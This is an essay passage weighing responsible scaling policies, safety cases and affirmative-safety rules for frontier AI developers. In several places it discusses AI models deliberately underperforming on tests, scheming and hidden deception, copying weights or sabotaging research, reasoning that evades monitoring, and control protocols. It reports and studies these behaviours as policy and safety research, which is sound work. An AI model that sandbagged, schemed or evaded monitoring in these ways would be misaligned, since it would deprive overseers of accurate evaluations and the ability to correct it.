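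This objection is better than the one about the name because it would apply whatever companies called their policies. Hubinger was right that a pause can last indefinitely if nobody meets the condition for ending it, and he said that the best route to a complete stop might be an RSP with thresholds "essentially impossible to meet". His actual disagreement with Aguirre was over who would decide whether a developer had met those thresholds.

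Connor Leahy and Gabriel Alfour made the most hostile version of the charge in late October 2023. They wrote that people in AI safety who privately believed all progress towards human-level AI should stop were publicly endorsing RSPs instead, which made a halt look like a fringe demand. METR had called its proposal a "pragmatic middle ground" between a moratorium and inaction. Amodei, in the same podcast, placed an indefinite or fixed pause at one end of a spectrum and building as fast as possible at the other. He had some sympathy for frightened people, but said "that extreme position doesn't make much sense to me either". Leahy and Alfour reported that people they met had repeatedly told them their view was a minority one and there was an acceptable way to keep scaling. They concluded that RSPs were helping to "safety-wash scaling".

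Leahy and Alfour called this lying, and several readers objected. One argued that someone who wants a minimum wage of $20 an hour can campaign for $15 because it has a better chance, and that this is dishonest only if they hide their preference for $20. Another asked whether most of the people the two had in mind held the private view. Karnofsky had said publicly that he would pause the whole world if he could.

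Even if the accusation of dishonesty is unfair, the claim about effects may be correct. Politicians who hear that experts favour a middle course may treat a halt as extreme. But the evidence for this effect comes from conversations recalled by two campaigners for a halt. Asking legislators what they thought of a moratorium before and after they heard about RSPs would have provided more convincing evidence.

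Another critic objected to the idea of a middle ground, writing that when someone proposes to kill you, you do not negotiate over how many limbs they may take. The comparison only works if scaling is as dangerous as the critic believed. To someone who thinks the risk is small, a compromise between stopping and continuing looks like ordinary politics.

### Thresholds without a level of acceptable risk

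In 2023 Simeon Campos compared RSPs with ISO 31000, the International Organization for Standardization's general guidelines for managing risk. He had been working with European and international standards bodies for ten months.

Under those guidelines, an organisation first decides how much risk it will accept, which in Campos's account means setting limits on how likely and how severe a harm may be. It then tries to identify everything that could go wrong, estimates the likelihood and severity of each, and changes the project until every estimate is within the limits. While the project runs, the organisation keeps checking those estimates and reports them to the people who bear the risk. If it cannot show that the risk is within the limits, it has failed, even if nothing has gone wrong.

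METR's scheme starts by identifying which capabilities would show that scaling is or might be unsafe, without first establishing how much risk would be acceptable. Campos questioned one of METR's own examples, a model that could make most people with a life sciences degree as good at developing a bioweapon as specialists with doctorates. He asked why the threshold was "most". If a million people hold such degrees and the model could do this for one in ten of them, it could create 100,000 new specialists and still be below the threshold. The threshold provides no basis for deciding whether that would be tolerable.

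A test that finds no dangerous capability therefore never shows, by itself, that the risk is low. Risk is a sum over all the ways harm could occur, each with its own probability and severity. A capability test covers only one or a few of those ways, and even for those it doesn't measure how often people would try to cause harm or how much damage they would do. Anyone who concludes that the risk is acceptable because the model failed the test has to supply the missing quantities, and Campos complained that RSPs did not.

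Campos had a similar complaint about vague adjectives. In its first policy, Anthropic called it "unlikely" that an ASL-3 model could survive on its own in the outside world. Campos asked whether this meant one chance in ten, a hundred or a thousand. He considered the first two alarming and doubted that anyone at Anthropic could demonstrate the third. If a company calls an event unlikely and it happens, outsiders cannot tell whether the company was careless or unlucky. By contrast, the US nuclear regulator requires reactor designs to have a calculated core damage frequency of at most once in 10,000 years.

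Campos also asked forecasters and AI safety researchers he knew for the annual probability that an ASL-3 system would cause human extinction, given how well people could then measure capabilities. Their estimates were several times 1 percent, with some as high as 5 percent. This informal poll is poor evidence about the real figure. He proposed a proper version, in which an independent body would choose a panel without conflicts of interest and publish its methods. The panel would estimate, among other things, the chance that a hostile state steals the model and the chance of a catastrophic accident before the next level's tests trigger. In MIRI's essay, Soares similarly proposed that independent actuaries assess each company's risks and help determine whether it should be allowed to continue.

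ISO 31000 would not by itself shift the burden of proof much, because a company chooses its own level of acceptable risk and could choose a high one. Campos admitted that many experts consider the standard weak. But a company that had to write down a 1 percent annual chance of catastrophe would find it harder to call its scaling responsible, and outsiders could dispute the number.

Estimating AI risk in numbers raises aysja's worry about false confidence again. Nuclear engineers understand how a reactor works and can calculate its accident risk from the failure rates of its parts. A forecaster who assigns 0.3 percent to an AI catastrophe is mostly reporting a judgement, and the decimal point may make it look like a measurement. Campos replied that nuclear engineers also understood rare accidents poorly when they began making such estimates in the 1970s, and that they improved with practice.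 Both critics thought companies knew too little to claim safety, but they disagreed about whether giving a rough number would make that ignorance easier or harder to see.

Companies have moved only partly toward Campos's position. The Seoul commitments define thresholds by risk, but most of the frameworks that followed still define them by capability.

### If the risk today were tiny

If everyone knew for certain that the next generation of models carried a one-in-a-million chance of catastrophe, Soares would have to give up his premise that "there is no responsible scaling of frontier AI systems right now", and with it most of his case for making scaling the exception. Leahy and Alfour, who put the chance that everyone dies above 10 percent unless progress stops, would lose their reason for calling an acceptable way to scale a myth. The unequal stakes would still matter, but if a catastrophe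 is a thousand times worse than a delay, going ahead would have the lower expected harm.

Wasil's point about who holds the evidence and Campos's demand for a stated limit would still apply, because both concern how anyone could know such a number. Collman's objection would no longer apply, but only because the imaginary authority has included dangers that nobody thought of, which no real authority can do.

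Someone can think present risk is low and still reject the existing default. The commenter who thought the current and next generations of models were probably safe still wanted a moratorium on scaling until countries agreed on RSPs they could all accept.

Developers have released several generations of models since 2023 without a catastrophe of the kind these critics fear. This is weak evidence against the high estimates of risk. If each of four generations had a 10 percent chance of causing a disaster, the chance of avoiding one across all four would be 66 percent. At 1 percent per generation, it would be 96 percent. The record so far is therefore only about 1.5 times as likely under the lower estimate, which is too little to change the mind of a critic who was confident to begin with.

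## The defenders' case that testing already burdens the developer

Defenders of if-then commitments argue that these policies make the developer responsible for testing, rather than leaving outsiders to prove that a model is dangerous. A developer with such a policy has to look for dangerous capabilities at its own expense and act on what it finds, while one without a policy can train a larger model and learn nothing about its risks. Defenders disagree about how much this improves safety, and most of them also want laws that go further.

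### Testing as an argument for safety

The defender who put the risk below 1 percent in 2023 was answering a critic who thought RSPs spared developers the burden of proof. The defender argued that a good policy requires a high-quality safety argument before each risky action, whether scaling or wider deployment. On this view, a developer that has to check whether its models are dangerous already carries the burden of proof, and people can then argue about whether its checks are good enough.

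The defender's example was the argument that a model is probably safe because Anthropic's tests placed it at ASL-2. This counts as an argument because a negative test result is evidence that the model lacks dangerous capabilities. Suppose a developer thinks there is a 10 percent chance that its new model has a dangerous capability, and its tests would catch that capability 90 percent of the time and never raise a false alarm. After a negative result, the chance falls to about 1 percent. If the tests would catch the capability only half the time, it falls to about 5 percent.

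The defender admitted that the argument could fail in several ways:

- A model might learn to do badly on tests deliberately before it learned to do the tasks in them.
- Some catastrophic action might be easier than anything in the tests.
- Capabilities might rise so fast that testing at every fourfold increase in effective compute would be too late.

The defender thought most of the remaining risk came from rapid increases in capability. The defender was therefore more confident that periodic tests showed a particular model to be safe than that they would keep continued scaling safe.

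A developer that must run tests may still be free to proceed when the results are inconclusive, as Anthropic was under its 2023 policy. The defenders' description fits the 2024 policy better because that policy required Anthropic to make an affirmative case.

Putting the burden of proof on developers might, in practice, produce much the same report as an if-then commitment. A commenter on Wasil's proposal in *Reframing the burden of proof* agreed that developers should carry the burden but preferred to call it a "burden of evidence". The commenter expected a typical company to report how much it had spent on red teaming (attacking its own system to find faults) and to say that it had found no problems. The difference between the two approaches would matter only if someone had the power to reject the report as inadequate.

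Company executives have usually had that power themselves. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research, thought in 2023 that a regulator could bring the risk below 5 percent by requiring well-implemented RSPs, but he thought less of voluntary ones. In *Ryan Greenblatt's Shortform* in May 2025, he mostly agreed with a reader who had called Anthropic's policy toothless. He expected subjective questions, such as whether a safety case was good enough, to depend on what Dario Amodei and his co-founder Jared Kaplan considered reasonable. If Anthropic could not meet even that standard, he thought its leaders would still do what they judged best, editing or loosening the policy if necessary rather than openly breaking its procedures.

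The defender had predicted that the argument from ASL-2 would eventually stop working. Anthropic announced ASL-3 protections that same May, and other developers also began to base their safety claims on safeguards, as *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing* describes. A developer that relies on safeguards has to show that they work, but this burden is light if an unsupported statement is enough, and some developers have offered only that. According to the same post, xAI said its security could stop a motivated non-state actor from stealing critical information about its models, but gave no justification. The post considers this claim very implausible. Google DeepMind did not justify its own security claim either, although the post considers that one credible.

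Having to write the argument may also affect the researchers themselves. A post on Redwood Research's blog raised the concern that safety cases put researchers in the mindset of arguing that a model is safe. One reader doubted that this would matter much, because calling the document a "risk report" would not make researchers more willing to discuss extreme dangers.

METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) points out that testing before release comes too late to catch a model that misbehaves during training or internal use. Such a model might sabotage research or copy its weights to computers outside the company. METR wanted developers to face rules like those for dangerous pathogens, which require strong security long before any deployment. Unlike a policy with conditions only for release, the defender's version of a good policy would cover this case, because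 it requires an argument before scaling as well as before deployment.

### Who has to be persuaded

Paul Christiano, who had designed much of METR's scheme, invited critics to identify concrete ways in which RSPs fail to manage risk. Joe Collman asked him whether "an unknown unknown causes a catastrophe" would qualify. Collman thought this possibility was reason enough to stop scaling, whether or not it counted as concrete, unless someone could clearly show that a little more would help with safety.

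Christiano agreed that unknown dangers were "a totally valid basis for concern", but argued that critics could not shift the burden of proof just by raising them and would have to persuade the people able to act. He thought RSPs made such debates easier, because critics can attack a published threshold as too high but have little to examine in a vague promise to be safe. In *What's up with "Responsible Scaling Policies"?*, a dialogue with Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, Greenblatt added that a written policy also makes it easier for employees to object internally or become whistleblowers.

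Christiano was right about the politics, since developers may train whatever the law allows and changing the law takes persuasion. But this does not settle who ought to lose when the evidence is inconclusive. Legislatures can and do assign the burden of proof simply by declaring who bears it. Since 1938, American drug makers have had to show that new drugs are safe before selling them. Congress imposed this requirement without evidence against any particular future drug, although it took about a hundred deaths from a poisonous medicine to persuade it.

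Christiano also called the risk from models below ASL-3 small but "non-negligible". He would have voted for a lower threshold, or for stricter protections on any system larger than LLaMA, a language model Meta had released that February. But he wrote that neither he nor Anthropic was the median voter or decision-maker, and that he would state his view and then try to convince people or find a workable compromise.

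Critics can fairly say this concedes their main point. If one of the scheme's designers saw real risk below the threshold, being below it does not show that a model is acceptably safe. Christiano, like Karnofsky, was defending a compromise that others might accept, but officials who read only the policy may mistake that compromise for a scientific finding.

Collman replied that Christiano, though not the median voter, was one of the most influential voices on the subject. He thought Christiano might be able to change officials' minds and should not underestimate that ability when deciding what compromise to aim for. Collman also expected regulators to respond only to problems they had concrete new evidence of, so he wanted rules to address unknown dangers explicitly from the beginning.

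### Compared with no commitment

Defenders of RSPs argue largely by comparing them with having no commitments at all. In *We're Not Ready*, Karnofsky (2023) objected to fighting an improvement on the status quo merely because people might mistake it for sufficient progress. He also feared that campaigning for an immediate pause could produce a "partial pause" that made matters worse. If governments banned large training runs but left companies free to improve their algorithms and build more hardware, progress might be extraordinarily fast once the ban ended. Karnofsky disclosed that he was married to Anthropic's president and had a financial interest in both Anthropic and OpenAI through her.

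Christiano gave two personal estimates in October 2023, when only one company had published a policy. He thought a very good RSP, implemented effectively, might reduce the risk tenfold. He also put the probability that the ASL-3 threshold in Anthropic's actual policy would trigger before an irreversible catastrophe at "well over 90%".

One commenter called the tenfold figure "wild". They expected the tests to lead to a pause of a few years at most, even if the tests worked almost perfectly, and that might not be enough to solve a very hard problem. Christiano explained that he was imagining countries coordinating to regulate AI and using export controls against those that stayed out, which goes well beyond voluntary adoption. In his scenario, their standards would identify more than 90 percent of unsafe systems, and the pause could last far longer than a few years if making AI safe proved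 extremely difficult. He believed this would take significantly less political will than an immediate global moratorium.

The commenter became less sceptical but still put the reduction at only about 1.25-fold. A 20 percent risk would fall to 16 percent by that estimate and to 2 percent by Christiano's. In his dialogue with Habryka, Greenblatt tentatively suggested a fivefold reduction.

Nothing close to Christiano's international system exists in late 2026, so nobody has been able to test the tenfold estimate. His other prediction came true when Anthropic announced ASL-3 protections before any irreversible catastrophe, although it had rewritten its thresholds and tests by then. This is only slight evidence for the 90 percent figure, since someone who gave the outcome a 70 percent chance would also have expected it.

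Even a tenfold reduction would not show that the remaining risk was acceptable. Someone who had estimated the risk of extinction at 10 percent would still estimate it at 1 percent, and Christiano thought it reasonable to complain that a private company causing such a risk was not "responsible". He added that someone more pessimistic might put the risk of global catastrophe above 10 percent even if every developer adopted a very good RSP.

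Critics also questioned whether RSPs should be compared with having no commitment. One told Karnofsky that few critics wanted to discard RSPs and keep the status quo; they wanted "something different". Whether that was possible depends partly on whether company policies serve as a floor for stricter laws or replace them. Christiano would have had significant reservations about RSPs if he had expected them to make regulation harder.

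### How safety buffers work

Defenders also rely on the buffers between a test's trigger and the dangerous level, which are supposed to ensure that any model a developer may keep scaling is still safe. The protection provided by Anthropic's original sixfold buffer depends on how it compares with the fourfold increase in effective compute between tests.

Suppose a model would become dangerous at 600 units of effective compute, and the company tests it after every fourfold increase. With a sixfold buffer, the test should trigger at 100 units. In the worst case, the company tests the model at 99 units, finds nothing and tests again at 396. The test then triggers, and the model still needs about 1.5 times as much effective compute to become dangerous. With a threefold buffer, the test would trigger only at 200 units. The company could then test at 199, find nothing and pass the dangerous level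 before the next test at 796. A buffer must therefore be larger than the interval between tests, and only the excess provides a margin of safety.

The details of the tests also make them more likely to trigger early. In 2023 Anthropic treated a model as showing early signs of autonomous replication, the ability to copy itself and survive without human help, if it passed half of a list of tasks. A commenter who had helped draft the testing method agreed with Christiano's 90 percent estimate but stressed that a model needed only a 10 percent success rate to pass a task. Testers would also spend about $1,000 on computing for each task, give the model good supporting software and train it on similar tasks first.

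The arithmetic depends on the developer knowing roughly where danger begins and on effective compute capturing everything that makes a model more capable. If someone discovered a technique worth a further doubling just after the developer had trained its model to 396 units, the model would jump to the equivalent of 792 units and be dangerous before anyone tested it again.

Greenblatt described a sudden improvement in 2026 in the problems models can solve without writing out their reasoning. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can solve hard competition mathematics problems this way, while earlier models could do only basic word problems. He guessed that OpenAI had changed the architecture so that the model performs more computation steps in sequence, though he also thought an ordinary increase in scale was a plausible cause.

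Better silent arithmetic makes other tests harder to trust, even though it is not a catastrophic capability itself. Researchers often read a model's written reasoning for signs that it is deceiving them, and Britain's AI Security Institute found that Astra's reasoning was much harder to monitor. In 2023, Greenblatt thought developers could mostly deal with AIs that interfere with evaluations by first checking whether the AIs were capable of interfering. A model that can do much of its thinking without writing it down is more capable of interfering and leaves less evidence if it does.

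Even with a buffer, a model still crosses from one level to the next at some point. One critic of Anthropic's 2023 policy imagined its researchers giving a 10 percent chance that the next fourfold step would produce an ASL-3 model. The critic thought it unclear whether Anthropic should proceed, and would have preferred it to put ASL-3 protections in place first. A defender replied that the policy was clear, because a model counted as ASL-2 until the tests triggered. The defender added that Anthropic could make detecting dangerous capabilities almost as likely as it wanted by using more sensitive tests, and so considered missed capabilities an engineering problem and saw no flaw in the basic approach.

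But more sensitive tests also produce more false alarms. If the tests were sensitive enough, every model would trigger them, and the developer could not scale at all without stronger safeguards. When a developer chooses how sensitive its tests should be, it also decides how much doubt should be enough to stop it from scaling.

The level of capability that counts as dangerous can also change. Anthropic measured a model's danger against what people could do without advanced AI, so it could return a model from ASL-3 to ASL-2 if society developed better defences or if dangerous information became more widely available. To avoid a race to the bottom, it did not count information that became available through other companies' language models. The same critic accepted better defences as a reason but not wider availability, because it might still be wrong for a company's model to provide plans for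 an autonomous weapon that had already leaked onto the internet.

### Proof of understanding for stronger models

Evan Hubinger's demand that developers prove they understand their strongest models is the last stage of a longer plan. In *RSPs are pauses done right*, he distinguishes capability evaluations from safety evaluations. Capability evaluations test whether a model could do something if it tried, such as copy itself to other computers, while safety evaluations test when it would try.

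If a model is too weak to take over, its motives matter much less, and developers can mostly rely on capability tests and protections against theft and misuse. For stronger models, Hubinger hoped that mechanistic interpretability, the study of how a model's internal parts produce its behaviour, would let developers rule out hidden deception. Governments would turn company policies into binding rules and eventually require this proof of understanding. A developer that could not provide it would have to move resources from scaling to interpretability.

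For models that might take over, this plan places the burden of proof on developers as firmly as the critics wanted. Collman doubted whether anyone would enforce it. Hubinger wanted governments to make the tests mandatory once good ones existed, but Collman answered that whether a test is necessary doesn't depend on whether it exists. He thought that if companies waited to define their higher safety levels, they would seem to be choosing whatever standard let them keep scaling. Hubinger replied that any measure of understanding written in 2023 would be easy to game, so he preferred to leave it undefined.

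Another commenter suggested that companies could commit to a process without knowing what the eventual test would be. A company might, for example, agree to train a model only if an outside board of sufficiently cautious experts judged it a good idea for global safety. The commenter argued that if no company would accept a condition it did not already expect to meet, RSPs were "a means to avoid pausing".

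Habryka raised a related problem in his dialogue with Greenblatt. A company that knows which test it must pass before it may continue has a strong incentive to pass it, whether or not the model is safe. He doubted that any safety benchmark could withstand billions or trillions of dollars of economic pressure. Greenblatt agreed that tests of whether a company may continue were very tricky. He was more optimistic about tests of whether a model had become dangerously capable, but did not claim that these would work if a company tried hard to make its model look less capable than it was.

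The proof that Hubinger's plan requires still does not exist in late 2026. In 2023 Greenblatt considered it quite unlikely that interpretability would support a good safety case within five years, and thought that requiring one would be close to a ban. In 2026 he did most of the transcript analysis for an investigation of an incident involving AI agents and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The agents had run for several days and left more than a thousand extremely long transcripts. He had to rely heavily on AI tools to make sense of them, and those tools often missed important details, made mistakes or were overconfident. He concluded that researchers have no good approach for understanding the actions and aims of large groups of AI agents. His team was trying to explain what agents had already done, while Hubinger's test would require a developer to show in advance that a model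 was not hiding anything dangerous.

Greenblatt was more hopeful about what he calls control, in which a developer argues that its safeguards would stop a model from doing serious harm without being caught, even if it tried. In 2023 he saw about a 70 percent chance that researchers could make good arguments of this kind for the first AIs that greatly speed up research. He estimated this would reduce the risk by a factor of three to five, while making the models perhaps half as useful. But he thought control would become much harder as models grew more capable, so it could postpone the need for the proof Hubinger wanted but not remove it.

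Meanwhile, developers have kept scaling. This fits Hubinger's plan only while their models are too weak to take over, and developers still have to test capabilities to establish that. The plan also assumed that developers would stop if they reached stronger models without the proof, but Anthropic's policy has not guaranteed this since its February 2026 rewrite.

### What the defenders concede

Christiano thought that in an ideal world the safest course would be to pause immediately until people were better prepared. He called it "defensible" for a company or country to continue if it had a good enough plan for detecting and reacting to increasing risk, which is a weaker claim than calling it safe. The commenter who had helped draft Anthropic's tests agreed that an individual company could defend continuing, but did not consider it sensible for the world as a whole. They saw perhaps a one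 in 1,000 chance that better software and further training could overcome the main limitations of existing AI agents, and said that for this reason they would not scale up existing systems if they ran the world.

Christiano also thought the public should demand more safety than developers were likely to volunteer, and that a sufficiently competent state would regulate immediately. Hubinger acknowledged that his particular plan would not work if nobody ever found a way to test understanding.

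In a later note on his dialogue with Habryka, Greenblatt wished he had said that AI companies probably would not pause unilaterally. He thought voluntary RSPs could still help by building consensus or encouraging companies to develop safeguards. He had also come to doubt that companies would commit in advance to specific tests that were hard to cheat, but thought they could commit to an outside review. The reviewer would examine the company's safety report and all the relevant internal evidence, then state publicly how great the risk was and whether the company was withholding anything important that the public should know.

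## Requiring developers to show safety before they scale

Akash Wasil's 2023 proposal did not settle what a developer would have to show. He admitted in a footnote to *Shifting the burden of proof* that nobody yet had concrete answers, and suggested one possible criterion, a nearly full understanding of how a model makes its decisions. *Affirmative safety* (Wasil, Clymer, Krueger and colleagues, 2024) proposed a rule under which a developer of high-risk AI would need more than "a mere absence of clear evidence of danger". The developer would have to persuade a regulator, before developing or deploying a system, that its activities keep certain risks below fixed ceilings.

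### Ceilings for eight kinds of risk

Under this rule the regulator would choose the categories of risk and the ceiling for each, whereas under a company policy the developer chooses them and also decides whether its own safeguards are good enough. *The Conscience Fallacy* (2026) objects that company frameworks let developers, whose own conduct is in question, decide which risks society should tolerate.

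Wasil and colleagues give eight categories, with ceilings that they offer only as illustrations:

| Ceiling | Risks |
|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | An unprecedented concentration of power; an economic shock from automation |
| 1 in 10,000 | Widespread increases in discrimination; misinformation that threatens national security or democratic institutions |
| 1 in 100,000 | AI-enabled biological weapons; AI-enabled cyberattacks; other major threats to national security; widespread loss of control |

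The loss-of-control category includes human extinction. A 1 in 100,000 chance of killing eight billion people amounts to 80,000 expected deaths, so the ceiling is less strict than it sounds.

The paper also does not give a period for these ceilings or specify whether they apply to a model, a company or the whole industry. If the ceiling for loss of control applied to each new model, and developers released 1,000 models over a decade, the total risk could reach about 1 percent. If it applied to the whole industry each year, the total over the decade would be at most 0.01 percent. A regulator would have to settle the period and scope before it could apply the ceilings.

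The rule also has a threshold, since it covers only high-risk AI. Wasil and colleagues include models that pose a serious risk to national security or public health, a definition they take from President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI. A developer could then argue that its model is too harmless to need a safety case, even though showing that the model is harmless is much of the safety case's purpose. A threshold based on computing power would be easier to check, because a developer knows roughly how many operations a training run will use before it starts. The same order required developers to report training runs above 10^26 operations.

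### What developers could offer as evidence

*Affirmative safety* describes technical evidence from a model's behaviour, from its internals and from the way its developer trained it.

The example for behaviour is a "sandwiching" experiment, in which the AI's ability lies between a novice's and an expert's. The novice helps train the AI by giving it feedback on a task. The expert then checks whether the AI has learned to do the task or only to give answers that look correct to a novice. If it has learned only to convince the novice, the same training method is unlikely to keep an AI honest once it knows more than its supervisors. OpenAI ran a related experiment in 2023, using a model the size of GPT-2 to supervise the much stronger GPT-4.

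Behavioural tests reveal little about whether a model behaves well for the right reasons, so the second kind of evidence comes from the model's internals. Researchers would prepare two models that give identical outputs on a chosen set of inputs. They would train one to follow its developer's instructions, and the other to follow them only when there are signs that it is being watched. The developer would have to tell the two apart using only its tools for reading a model's internals. In a harder version, there are 100 models, and the developer doesn't know how many are deceptive.

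Success would be good evidence that the tools can find deception that researchers planted. Deception that arose by accident in ordinary training might look different inside the network, and nobody can test the tools on it until someone finds an example. The paper concedes that, as of 2024, mechanistic interpretability had produced no finding that could meaningfully strengthen a safety argument.

The most ambitious evidence would come from the training process. The paper describes a hypothetical way of building AI with mathematical guarantees, so that a developer could prove that a system will stay within stated bounds. It might use proof-carrying code, in which each program comes with a proof that it meets its specification and a computer checks the proof. Someone still has to write the specification, and "This system will not help to cause a catastrophe" is harder to state formally than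 "This program never divides by zero."

Developers would also have to show that they run their organisations safely. They would need security strong enough to protect a model's weights, and plans to alert government officials to a sudden danger and shut a system down. For safety culture, the paper cites the International Atomic Energy Agency, whose assessors watch how a nuclear plant operates, interview its staff and examine its past decisions.

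The paper doesn't explain how a regulator would turn a successful sandwiching experiment and a healthy safety culture into a probability of 1 in 100,000. Establishing that probability by testing alone would take hundreds of thousands of independent trials without a failure. The paper relies more on understanding, and quotes the physicist Richard Feynman on the loss of the space shuttle Challenger in 1986. Hot gas had eroded the seals in the shuttle's boosters on earlier flights without causing a disaster. Feynman argued that those flights didn't guarantee the next one would be safe unless engineers completely understood the erosion.

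### How far the nuclear comparison goes

*Affirmative safety* takes nuclear power as its main precedent. The American design limit for core damage is once in 10,000 years per reactor. If each of the world's roughly 440 reactors only just met that limit, one would suffer core damage about every 23 years. Societies can tolerate this partly because a damaged core can stay inside its containment building. About half the core melted at Three Mile Island in 1979, but little radiation escaped. An AI that has escaped human control has no comparable barrier, so a regulator would need to set a much lower limit for loss of control than the one for core damage.

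It would also have much less evidence to go on, since nobody has failure rates for the parts of a neural network as engineers do for pumps and valves. A model may also behave better if it recognises a test, a problem that doesn't arise when inspecting a reactor.

The paper's other nuclear figure is a limit on the risk of deaths from reactor accidents, which plants must keep below 0.1 percent of certain other risks that Americans already face. The main text gives only the 0.1 percent, which would be alarming as an absolute probability, and leaves the comparison to a footnote. A relative limit might suit AI better than an absolute one, because it limits how much a new danger can add to the ones people already live with.

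Readers of Wasil's 2023 post disagreed about which industry AI regulators should copy. One preferred aviation to medicine because aviation regulators have a better reputation. Another replied that hardly anyone complains that flying is too safe, but patients do complain when a regulator holds up a useful drug. This reader expected AI regulators to face complaints like the patients'. That seems right, because people who already use AI every day would notice if a regulator held back a better version.

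### A prohibition until scientists agree

The strictest version of the idea is the Future of Life Institute's one-sentence *Statement on Superintelligence*, which calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that developers can build it safely and keep it under control, and the public strongly supports building it. Its early signatories included Geoffrey Hinton, Steve Bannon and Prince Harry, according to Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025), which reported the launch on October 22 of that year. The statement has since gathered more than 70,000 signatures.

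The statement would require more of developers than Wasil and colleagues' proposal, under which a developer has to convince one regulator that a risk is below a stated number. Under the statement, developers would have to convince scientists in general, but it doesn't specify a number or who would judge when a consensus exists. A determined minority of experts could probably keep the prohibition in place for a long time.

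The second condition requires public acceptance, which people could withhold even from a system that every scientist considered safe, perhaps because it would put them out of work. Anthony Aguirre, the institute's co-founder, complained that nobody building these systems had been asking humanity whether it agreed. A regulator cannot address that complaint by only checking whether risks stay below a ceiling.

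*Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026) presents the statement and a US poll that the institute released with it. In the poll, 64 percent thought superintelligence should not be developed until scientists agree that it is safe and controllable, and 5 percent supported the current, unregulated development of AI. Max Tegmark, the institute's president, said that "95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence". The 5 percent figure doesn't support that, since someone can dislike unregulated development and still want their own country to build superintelligence first. The 64 percent figure is more relevant, though it comes from a campaign's own poll.

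Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who signed the proposal, described it as "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", only a requirement for adequate safety measures. His description fits the proposal's structure, even though the text uses the word "prohibition", because development is forbidden by default and evidence can lift the prohibition.

The statement also has a trigger, since it applies only to superintelligence. Its supporters don't define superintelligence consistently. The statement's preamble refers to systems that significantly outperform all humans on "essentially all" cognitive tasks, while Hardin's definition requires only "most". A developer's AI could be well past Hardin's threshold and still short of the preamble's. Developers also cannot reliably predict what a larger model will be able to do, so a developer who scaled right up to either threshold might cross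 it by accident.

### Whether the rule is a ban

One commenter told Wasil in 2023 that if he wanted to ban AI development, he should say so. The commenter argued that nobody knew what a proof of safety would look like, so requiring one would stop all development. The commenter thought such a requirement made sense only where people already know that some designs are safe and want manufacturers to show that they have used one.

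Wasil replied that putting the burden of proof on developers seemed quite different from a ban. The difference is that a ban lasts until lawmakers change their minds, whereas a developer can end its own exclusion by producing the evidence, and so has a reason to pay for the research. Until a developer succeeds, though, the requirement blocks any model that cannot meet the standard, just as a ban would. Wasil had already accepted this in his post, writing that until companies could develop tests to prove safety, "we should err on the side of caution."

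Whether the rule would stop a model depends on the standard and on how capable the model is. The developer of a weak model can argue that it couldn't cause a catastrophe, and a regulator might accept that. For the strongest models of late 2026, no developer has published a case that supports a ceiling anywhere near 1 in 100,000. At that level the commenter is right, and the rule would at first work as a ban on stronger models. People who think scaling is very dangerous will see that as an advantage.

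The commenter also worries that officials may start to accept something else if nobody can meet a rule as written, and this is harder to answer. They might ask for six thousand pages of paperwork, which only a large company could produce, or for proof of some narrow property, such as a model never printing a racial slur. Developers would then have official approval without having shown that their models are safe, and the public might trust them more than before.

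A different critic asked why AI developers should carry this burden before anyone has shown that AI is dangerous, arguing that the same demand would have stifled many earlier inventions. Another participant replied that makers of houses, bridges and children's toys all have to certify that their products are safe. That comparison is only partly useful, because inspectors know how to test a bridge, and the rule for toys doesn't keep them off the market for years while researchers work out what makes a toy safe.

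### Evidence that only scaling can provide

In a separate discussion that year, another commenter agreed with Wasil that placing the burden of proof on those who want to scale was safer and probably appropriate. But the commenter worried that the rule might be circular. If researchers can learn whether a larger model is safe only by training and studying it, a developer would need permission to scale before it could gather the evidence required for that permission.

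Drug regulators have the same difficulty, since no company can show that a drug is safe in people without giving it to people. They therefore approve testing one phase at a time. Animal studies justify a trial in a few dozen volunteers, and that trial justifies a larger one.

Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, proposes something similar for a hypothetical US government project to build AI that matches or exceeds humans in every cognitive area. The technical team would have to present a safety case to a board at several points:

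- before pre-training, the first and largest stage of training;
- before post-training, which improves the model in particular areas and adds safety features;
- before anyone uses the model inside the project;
- before the model gets access to further systems, data or computing power.

The board would need a supermajority to let the project continue. Hastings-Woodhouse expects that when tests are inconclusive, fear of a foreign rival will tempt the project to accept some risk of catastrophe. Requiring a supermajority would make it harder to accept that risk.

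Staged approval helps because each safety case only has to cover the next step. A team could get permission to train a model in a sealed data centre without showing that the model would be safe on the internet, then use what they learned to argue for further permission. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) likewise calls for safety cases to cover a system's whole life, not only its deployment.

The first checkpoint remains a problem because, before pre-training, the team has no model to study. It has to predict the new model's behaviour from smaller ones, and new capabilities sometimes surprise even the developers. If a model could do serious harm while still in training, as Hastings-Woodhouse thinks possible, a sealed data centre might not be enough either. Hastings-Woodhouse accepts that watertight safety cases for very advanced models may be impossible before anyone has trained them, and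 concludes that pauses are likely to be necessary. Researchers could study existing models during a pause, but it is unclear whether that would teach them enough about the next one. Staged approval therefore reduces the circularity but may not remove it.

### Whether developers could meet the standard in time

In *AI companies are unlikely to make high-assurance safety cases* (January 2025), Ryan Greenblatt considered a scenario in which, within four years, a company builds and uses the first AI that can outperform top human experts at virtually all cognitive work. He put the chance that the company would succeed in making a high-assurance safety case below 20 percent.

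He used "high-assurance" to mean, roughly, a thorough argument that outsiders could audit, showing that the company would cause less than a 0.25 percent chance of existential catastrophe over its lifetime. He chose 0.25 percent because he judged that, at about that level of risk, going ahead without further delay would be acceptable on typical moral views. He based this partly on a comparison with the number of people who die each year anyway. Considered only as a probability, this limit is 250 times the illustrative ceiling for loss of control in *Affirmative safety*, and he still thought companies would fail to meet it.

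One reason was that the company would have to secure its model against the highest-priority operations of the most capable states, and he doubted that any AI company could do that within four years.

The other was scheming, in which an AI pretends to share its developer's aims while pursuing its own. Greenblatt thought there was perhaps a 15 percent chance that the evidence would be favourable enough to lower his estimate of scheming to around 3 percent. Even then, the company would need further evidence that was about 13 times likelier if the AI was safe than if it was not. Control measures, which limit the harm a scheming AI can do, might supply that evidence. But he saw about a 40 percent chance that even a tenfold improvement from control would be infeasible without making the company uncompetitive.

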